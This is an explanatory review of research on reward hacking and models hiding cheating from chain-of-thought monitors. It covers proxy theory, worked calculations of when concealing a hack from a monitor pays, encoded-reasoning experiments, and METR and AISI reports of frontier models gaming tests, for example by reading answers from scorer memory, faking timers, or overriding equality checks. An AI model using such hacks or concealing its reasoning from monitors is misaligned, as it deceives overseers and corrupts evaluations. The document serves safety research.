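After training, the question-answering models invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on running tests. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test its rater wrote, while one from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set but failed its rater's first test. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become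 lazier.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the question-answering half of the study. The researchers examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not distinguish true arguments from false ones. The model in training received only the start of each passage, and in their check 86% to 89% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can raise its reward only by sounding right. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same answer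 letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance and the hacking did not return. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but the older model or its prompt probably contributed too.

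In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real judges often lack time to check a long document. These are reasonable grounds for studying weak judges, but they do little to justify using a model that cannot find the answer either, because such a model has no honest way to earn more reward in the experiment.

The programming result is more reliable. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human ratings.

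### Whether evasion requires intent

In each of the four cases, the evaluator could see only part of what mattered, some variants did well on that part alone, and training or selection kept them. Words such as "trick", "mislead" and "play dead" suggest that the system knew what its evaluator wanted and set out to deceive it, but none of the cases needs that explanation. Lehman and colleagues state that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality, and Chu and colleagues put "cheat" in quotation marks. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", but they mean that the developers did not intend it, and they leave open what the model intended.

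A system that understood its evaluator could adapt to a new check the first time it encountered one, whereas a habit produced by selection should fail until further selection repairs it. The organisms fit the second description, since Ofria's random inputs reduced the problem before the population evolved a way around them. The programs are a less clear case, because they passed tests that raters had only just written. But simple tests tend to resemble each other, so training on two of them could prepare a program for most of the rest.

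Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by applying a probe, a small classifier, to the model's internal activity. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The model may have had no internal record that its program was wrong, or the probe may have been detecting the wrong thing.

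Ofria's organisms did not intend to evade his measurements, but the measurements were just as wrong as if they had. A reasoning model could also hide its cheating without wishing to deceive, so developers can't rule out hidden cheating by arguing that the model has no such wish. They also can't conclude from hidden cheating alone that the model wishes to deceive.

### How close these cases come to graded reasoning

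When developers grade a chain of thought, they read text that is separate from the answer, that the model may not need, and that starts out as ordinary human language. The older cases share some of these features.

| Case | What the evaluator examined | Separate from the task output? | Needed to do the task? | Starts as human language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Video of its movements | No | Yes | No |
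| Organisms | Copying speed in a test | Yes, a separate trial | No | No |
| CycleGAN | The map | No | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | The answer and an argument for it | Partly, the argument | No | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | The program | No | Yes | No, code |
| Graded reasoning | Text written before the answer | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

The robot hand is probably the best-known case, but it is the weakest match for chain-of-thought reward hacking. The raters watched the hand's behaviour directly, and the hand gave no account of its plans from which it could omit anything. The organisms are a closer match because they lost nothing by behaving differently in the test. Similarly, a model that can cheat without writing about it can omit the incriminating sentences without giving up the cheat.

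The question-answering models resemble chain-of-thought reward hacking in the most respects, but their experiment also has the most serious flaws. The models gave their answer before arguing for it, so the argument could not have helped them reach it. The argument was also meant to persuade from the start, whereas a chain of thought that nobody grades is not written to please a reader. Wen and colleagues showed persuasive text becoming more persuasive, which is different from informative text losing its information.

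Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a signal lost its value to those who relied on it. Small robots looking for food carried blue lights, which other robots could use to find the food. When the robots had to compete, the researchers expected them to leave the lights off. Some still lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the lights. These robots were hiding from rivals rather than an evaluator, but they did not need the light, just as a model does not need some of the reasoning it writes to reach its answer.

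CycleGAN is the best precedent for cases in which the model needs its reasoning to do the task. $G$ had only the map to work from, so $F$ could not leave the information out, and it learned to hide the information in a map that looked normal. Similarly, a reasoning model would write a chain of thought that looks innocent but contains the plan in code. This should be harder to learn than hiding information in a map. CycleGAN's training could calculate which pixels to change, while a model trained only on a reward for each finished text has to produce a working code by chance before training can reinforce it.

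## What theory and forecasters expected before the experiments

The old cases show that optimising a proxy can go wrong, but not which proxies are safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and found that almost no proxy is guaranteed to avoid it. Whether a model will hide its cheating from a monitor is a separate question, and researchers who made relevant predictions before 2025 disagreed.

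### When a proxy is safe

The definition compares policies two at a time. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to earn, and $J_2(\pi)$ the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward.

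Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much to the owner. A designer can therefore sometimes leave items out of the proxy, but not if the omitted items are together worth more than something the proxy rewards.

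This robot has only eight possible plans. A language model chooses words by probability, so it has a continuous range of policies, and the result for that range is much more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first exception, but the theorem allows both.) A proxy that scores every policy the same gives training nothing to learn from, and one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is as hard to write down as the true reward. There are therefore no useful unhackable proxies over this set of policies.

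The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted average, and weights can shift by any small amount. Suppose a model can do honest work, worth 1 to its developers, or use hack A or hack B, both worth 0. The proxy pays 1 for honest work, 0.1 for hack A and 0.2 for hack B. Compare two policies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hack B every time | 0 | 0.20 |
| Hack A 95% of the time, honest work 5% | 0.05 | 0.145 |

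The proxy ranks the first policy higher, but the developers would prefer the second, so the rewards meet the formal definition of hackable. Honest work still earns the most under both rewards, so a training algorithm that found the best policy for this proxy would produce an honest model.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies with close to the best proxy score. In the example, a model that is honest 90% of the time and otherwise uses hack A gets a proxy reward of 0.91. One that is honest 89.5% of the time and otherwise uses hack B gets 0.916. The worse policy again gets the higher proxy reward. The developers lose only half a percentage point of honest work, but the definition does not distinguish that loss from a disaster.

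Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. They observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that nobody needs to worry about such cases. They concede that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

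For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem. It needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. Even the corrected theorem helps a designer little in practice, because it guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists but not that the designer has chosen one.

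These theorems don't predict which policy training will produce. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about the path training takes, because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and then changes abruptly when optimisation improves. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how much reward each strategy gets and how easily the model can reach it. The strength of optimisation also matters, because hacking increases with pressure on an imperfect proxy. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues for this finding.

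### A monitor as part of the reward

A CoT monitor is another proxy. Its developers want to know whether the model cheated, but the monitor measures whether the text looks like a cheating model's reasoning. Developers who add its verdict to the reward hope that each proxy will cover the other's gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed combining rewards, for instance by taking the lowest of several, among possible defences. It suggested that a combination might be harder to hack, but warned that some bad behaviour could score well on all of them at once.

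The earlier comparison between open and silent hacks left out the monitor's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding model gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. Honest work passes 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. An open hack, which the model plans in its written reasoning, always passes, but the monitor flags it 95% of the time. A silent hack, which the model carries out without writing down the plan, passes with probability $q$, and the monitor flags it 5% of the time.

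| Strategy | Passes the tests | Flagged | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 35% | 5% | 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33 |
| Open hack | 100% | 95% | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Silent hack, $q$ = 0.8 | 80% | 5% | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Silent hack, $q$ = 0.2 | 20% | 5% | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

Adding the monitor makes open cheating the worst strategy in the table. Whether honest work or silent cheating replaces it depends on $q$. Hiding earns more when

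$$0.95\,q > 0.95 \times 0.35, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.35$$

The monitor flags honest work and silent hacks at the same 5% rate, so its flags don't affect which of the two gets more reward. That depends on whether the cheat works more often, when the model doesn't write it out, than honest work succeeds. Hiding is therefore most attractive on tasks that are hard to do properly and easy to cheat on. If the task is impossible, honest work gets no reward, so any silent hack that sometimes passes does better.

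A harsher penalty would not change this. If a flagged attempt scored −10 instead of 0, honest work and silent hacks would each lose another 0.5 on average, because the monitor flags both 5% of the time, and the threshold would stay at 0.35. The larger penalty would only make the open hack, already a losing strategy, worse relative to the other two.

A better monitor would change it. If the monitor also reads the program and flags a share $m$ of silent hacks, hiding wins only when

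$$q > \frac{0.35 \times 0.95}{1 - m}$$

With $m$ at 50%, the silent hack has to pass about 67% of the time for hiding to win. Once $m$ exceeds about 67%, it would have to pass more than 100% of the time, so hiding can't win.

The incentive to hide a hack also depends on which hacks the monitor misses. The monitor in the table catches 95% of open hacks and 5% of silent ones, so leaving the plan out of the reasoning makes a large difference to the reward. If a monitor instead missed hacks at random, flagging a share $c$ of them whatever the reasoning contained, an open hack would earn $1-c$ and a silent one $q(1-c)$. Since $q$ is never more than 1, leaving out the plan would never help, and it would lower the reward whenever writing the plan made the hack more reliable. With $c$ at 95% and $q$ at 0.8, open hacks would earn 0.05 and silent ones 0.04.

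Such a monitor doesn't have to be very accurate. Honest work earns more reward than the open hack as long as $1-c$ is below 0.33, so a monitor that misses 30% of hacks at random would be enough to favor honest work, while one that misses only 5% of openly planned hacks may not be if its misses aren't random. The same issue arose with Christiano's raters, since random mistakes average out but an illusion the raters share does not. A real CoT monitor's errors will depend on the text it reads. But in a honeypot environment, where researchers know which attempts cheated, they can build a monitor with random errors by randomly reversing a fixed share of correct verdicts.

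### Why training may not find the best policy

At $q$ = 0.8, silent cheating is clearly the best of the three strategies, but training can reinforce it only if the model sometimes does it. DeepSeek's recipe samples 16 outputs per question. If the model cheats silently in one output in 2,000, an example will appear about every 125 questions, compared with about every 625,000 questions if the rate is one in ten million.

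Even a strategy that does turn up grows slowly while it is rare. In a simple model of training, the policy has one adjustable number for each strategy, and a higher number makes that strategy more probable. If the model uses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, the strategy earns $r_i$ and the average reward over all attempts is $\bar{r}$, then the average training step changes the number for strategy $i$ in proportion to

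$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Suppose the model initially works honestly 50% of the time, hacks openly 49.95% of the time and hacks silently 0.05% of the time. The average reward is about 0.19. The push towards honest work is 0.5 × (0.33 − 0.19), or about 0.07. The push towards the silent hack is 0.0005 × (0.76 − 0.19), or about 0.0003. The push towards honest work is about 250 times as strong, although the silent hack earns more than twice as much reward.

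Early training therefore mostly replaces open cheating with honest work. Once it has, the average reward is near 0.33, so the silent hack, which earns 0.76, continues to spread. Developers who stopped training at that point would see less cheating and might reasonably think the penalty had worked. The blogger thezvi describes the same sequence informally in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 experiment: fooling the monitor is the best solution, but it is harder to find than giving up the hack.

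The delay could also keep models honest, because they usually get better at the task during training, which raises the threshold. If honest work has an 85% pass rate by the time silent hacks become common, it earns 0.81, so a silent hack that works 80% of the time no longer has an advantage.

How rare silent hacks are at the start of reinforcement learning depends on the model's existing habits. A reasoning model has already learned from human text, much of which is people explaining what they are about to do. If the model nearly always announces a hack before using it, training has few silent examples to strengthen. But people also change code without saying why, so the model probably leaves out its reasons sometimes.

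Developers often add a further restraint by penalising the model for drifting from where it started. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $\pi_0(i)$ is the starting probability of strategy $i$, the best policy under this penalty gives each strategy a probability

$$\pi(i) \propto \pi_0(i)\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

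A strategy's final share therefore depends on its reward and on how common it was at the start. With the same starting shares and $q$ = 0.8, the results are:

| Restraint | Honest work | Open hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 49.95% | 0.05% |
| Strong ($\beta$ = 0.2) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Medium ($\beta$ = 0.1) | 88% | 5% | 6% |
| Weak ($\beta$ = 0.05) | 16% | under 0.1% | 84% |

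The rewards are the same in every row, but halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a mostly honest model into one that mostly cheats silently. But a strong restraint also preserves the open cheating that the model started with. These calculations treat each strategy as a single choice, whereas a real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, so the particular values of $\beta$ mean little. The calculations still show that two laboratories could use the same monitor on the same task and report opposite results without either making a mistake.

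### Forecasts that pointed to hiding

Long before anyone trained a reasoning model, Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, for much the same reason that longer programs have more bugs. They also worried about rewards that depend on abstract ideas. Neural networks would have to learn these rewards, and a neural network can give an unusual input far too high a score. A chain-of-thought monitor fits this description because it is a neural network used to judge something as abstract as whether a model is planning to cheat.

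The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. The paper describes the general problem as a contest between a potentially powerful agent and a static reward function that cannot respond. One remedy it proposes is to make the reward function an agent too, which would search for behaviour that scores well but that people dislike. The paper adds that this checker would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks.

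They also proposed trip wires, which are vulnerabilities that developers introduce on purpose and monitor, stopping the agent if it exploits one. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire, deliberately avoid it and still cause harm in a less obvious way. This warning is the closest the paper comes to describing obfuscated reward hacking, but the agent in it understands that it is being tested, and an agent can hide its cheating without understanding that.

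Arbital's entry on the nearest unblocked strategy argues in more detail that blocking one bad behaviour can lead to another, using a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to researching a drug that is not on the list of penalised drugs, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. Each new plan is close to the previous one because plans similar to a high-scoring plan tend to score highly for the same reasons. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the new strategy may be just as dangerous as the one it replaces.

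The entry lists three preconditions. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, there must be too many options for people to map completely, and the designers must lack an exact description of what they want. Training a reasoning model against a monitor seems to meet all three. Reinforcement learning is a search for reward. A model can describe, disguise or leave out a plan in countless ways, and nobody has an exact test for honest reasoning. But the argument is about which strategies score well, and training may not find the policy that scores best.

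A commenter on the entry raised a different objection. The commenter agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would ever be needed, believing that no sensible person would build a system to maximise something and then subtract an improvised penalty for bad solutions. "That looks totally doomed", the commenter wrote. A system that rewards a model for passing tests, but cancels the reward whenever a monitor flags the solution, is roughly of this kind.

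Some later warnings mention the model's thoughts directly. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". His warning is more careful than many later ones because it allows for both effects, though he does not say which will be larger.

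Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the prediction in almost its final form, that training bad thoughts out of the chain of thought would leave a model with obfuscated bad thoughts. The evidence for the date is weaker than for the other forecasts because it rests on his recollection. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Kokotajlo recalled in 2025, after OpenAI had published its result, that people had speculated about this in internal discussions since 2023 and probably earlier. His account is plausible, particularly since others were writing similar things at the time.

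Roger and Greenblatt (2023), of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the fullest argument in print in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They pointed out that developers usually reward correct answers and may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because the steps make the text too long or are not what the user wants to read. If the model needs those steps, it earns the most reward by keeping them in a form that the reader does not recognise. In this "encoded reasoning", as they called it, the model would use harmless-looking choices of wording to carry intermediate results, much as CycleGAN used faint patterns in its maps.

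To show that a language model could hide its reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt built a task in which GPT-3.5 had to guess a user's politics and then agree with them. The user's biography gave only a year of birth, an age and whether the user liked the president elected when they were that age. The model did poorly if it answered at once, because it first had to work out the election year. Roger and Greenblatt assigned a different bland opening sentence to each of the 18 possible election years and trained the model on 2,000 examples that used this code. The model then agreed with users more often than one that answered directly, without appearing to reason about their politics. A model trained to open with one of the 18 sentences at random did not improve, so the improvement came from the information encoded in the sentence.

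Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can learn encoded reasoning from examples, but they did not claim that reward alone would produce it. Even with the code spelled out for it, the model failed to learn it accurately in two of six training runs. They also gave reasons to doubt that encoded reasoning would arise naturally. It is very rare in the text that models learn from, and an earlier study had found that rewording a model's reasoning did not hurt its answers to math and logic problems, which it should have done if the exact wording carried hidden information. But they noted that reinforcement learning can teach things that are rare in human data, as it did with AlphaGo, if models can "explore their way into it". They expected the risk to increase as models became stronger.

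Encoding is a harder way to hide a cheat than the silent hack, and a model needs it only when the cheat requires written planning. In the worked example, a code is a way to raise $q$. Roger and Greenblatt's doubts apply mainly to codes, so they give little reassurance that models won't simply leave a cheat out of their written reasoning.

### The case for grading the steps

Over the same period, other researchers argued that developers should pay more attention to a model's reasoning and less to its results. They called this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer. Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, illustrated the idea in *The spectrum* (2022) with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood the parts and the plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes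 unfold in space.

Ought gave two reasons for using process supervision instead of training AI on results. First, the results for some questions, such as the effect of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on. Second, any measure of results is a proxy that a capable enough system will learn to game, possibly by compromising the sensors or institutions that do the measuring. Ought called process supervision "safety by construction" because a system that is never trained on results has no such measure to game.

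The argument depends on that condition, which a reward based on tests and a monitor does not meet. Ought warned that mixing the two is dangerous, because once designers track an overall score and adjust every part of a system to raise it, the parts soon stop meaning what they were supposed to mean. It also expected strong pressure to do this, because training directly on a score can nearly always improve it. For a system that grades reasoning and rewards results together, Ought's view is closer to the forecasts of hiding than its enthusiasm for process supervision suggests.

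In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. Without a learned scorer, training on final answers alone gave 23.5% wrong answers, close to the 22.3% from imitating human solutions. The gap in reasoning errors was much larger. Even with a learned scorer to pick the best solution, the model trained only on final answers had wrong steps in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on graded steps.

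They gave two further reasons that their experiment did not test. People can only approve steps they understand, so training on approval should favour understandable reasoning, whereas training on results may favour any strategy that works. Process supervision should also remove the incentive to tamper. For example, an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction may learn to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself when it happens, later changes in users' preferences do not affect the assistant's reward, so training does not reinforce the nudging.

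Uesato and colleagues, who favoured grading the reasoning steps, also considered training on results while watching for tampering and penalising it. They were sceptical because this works only for tampering that people can detect, and it risks fixing the most noticeable problems while leaving subtler ones. They added that written steps may not reflect what happens inside the network, especially where deception is possible.

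The best-known result in favour of process supervision came from OpenAI the next year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. They trained one scorer on these judgements and another on whether the final answer was right, then used each scorer to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem. The step-based scorer's choices were right 78.2% of the time on the main test. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-based scorer.

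Lightman and colleagues called process supervision inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using the result as a stand-in for it. They also argued that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better, so developers would have no commercial reason to avoid it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented the method as a way to train a model directly to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse.

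Lightman and colleagues did not train a model against the scorer, however. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and intentionally left reinforcement learning for later. Picking good solutions from a large pool was a real test of the scorer, but no model had the chance to adapt its writing to it. The results support the claim that training a scorer on graded steps makes it a better judge of mathematics, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would stay reliable once a model trained against it. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the paper, went on to lead OpenAI's 2025 experiment on that question.

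In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* took a position between the two sides: better reward models can in principle remove reward gaming, but whether they will in practice is one of the largest open questions about the approach. One could likewise say that better monitors can remove it in principle, but that whether they will in practice is an open question.

The two sides' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides were mostly describing different rewards. If the developers in the worked example dropped the tests and rewarded the model only for avoiding a flag, honest work and silent hacks would each earn 0.95, so neither cheating nor solving the problem would earn anything extra. The developers would then need a grader that could recognise good work as well as bad. Silent cheating would earn extra reward only if they brought the tests back.

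Uesato and colleagues noted that in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers already discourages bad reasoning. They expected this to be less true elsewhere. For example, a model can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. In the worked example, mathematics corresponds to a low $q$, where grading and results favour the same behaviour. Uesato and colleagues trained models against graded steps, but only on mathematics problems. To test the forecasts that models would hide their cheating, researchers needed a task on which cheating earns more reward than honest work even when the model writes nothing about it.

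## How often reward hacking occurs and how it changes with capability

The catalogue gives no rates of reward hacking. To measure a rate, researchers have to choose the faulty rewards or the test tasks in advance and count every run. Two groups ran controlled studies of this kind in 2022, one with small agents and one with language models that predate today's reasoning models. Since 2025, evaluators have also counted how often commercial models cheat on tests.

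### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, paired each with a true reward, and trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

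For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. For four of those five, it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, and the networks' behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

One of these transitions happened when the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. If 20 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and everyone slows to 27 metres per second when it merges, the average speed is 27. If it stays stopped while the other 20 drive at 30, the average is 28.6, so the proxy reward is higher even though the waiting car never completes its journey.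 Developers who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this behaviour.

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable in other ways. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent better information and lowered the true reward slightly. One Riverraid proxy caused no problems as the networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

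Pan and colleagues built these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in general. The count also depends on what they took the true reward to be. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded. The researchers counted this as misalignment because the treatment cost more, but a doctor might well disagree. Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward too. When a Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

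### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward model before the reward model stops being useful. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

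They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{with } d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

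| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 150 answers is better than choosing from six, but choosing from 22,000 is hardly better than from six. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 in this example. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watched only that score would not notice they had passed the peak.

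For reinforcement learning the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The true reward again rises and then falls, but more gently, because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. The formula still fit the results, which is better evidence for it than a curve fitted after the fact.

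One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, while the gold model scored that answer at −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored this higher than the sponge. The gold model was therefore a flawed judge as well, and the experiment measured only the gap between two reward models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the further gap between a judge's labels and what people want.

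Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation. Increasing the size of the policy had little effect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

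A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not improve the trade-off in Gao and colleagues' experiment. It worked like stopping training early, though they thought this result might depend on their training settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should help more. If developers retrain it $k$ times at equal distances, each stage covers $d/k$, and adding up the stages gives

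$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining, a prediction from the formula that they did not test. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same with each retraining.

More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

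$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further no longer raises the ceiling. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves too far. Their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and the researchers expected that the curves might no longer hold for models that could.

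### Cheating on METR's tests in 2025

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, began to see frequent cheating when it tested the reasoning models of 2025. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the most detail on OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run.

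One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that found the answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the timer depended on, which made the program appear almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 replaced the equality test with one that always returned true.

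The same model's hacking rate therefore ranged from under 1% to 100%, depending on the task. METR suggests RE-Bench may have encouraged hacking because the model could read the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

The true rates may be higher, because METR's two detection methods each missed some hacks in a test. To compare the methods, METR applied both to runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and together they found five hacks. Inspecting unusually high scores caught three of the five, and a language model reading the transcripts caught four.

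METR's tests give no reward, so METR takes this cheating as evidence that training had rewarded similar behaviour. This fits with the hacks OpenAI found in its own training runs.

### Rates in 2026

A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

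| Cheating attempts scored as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of what Sol could do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated in tests of hacking skill, where they must find a hidden string inside a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The technology news site The Decoder reported rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

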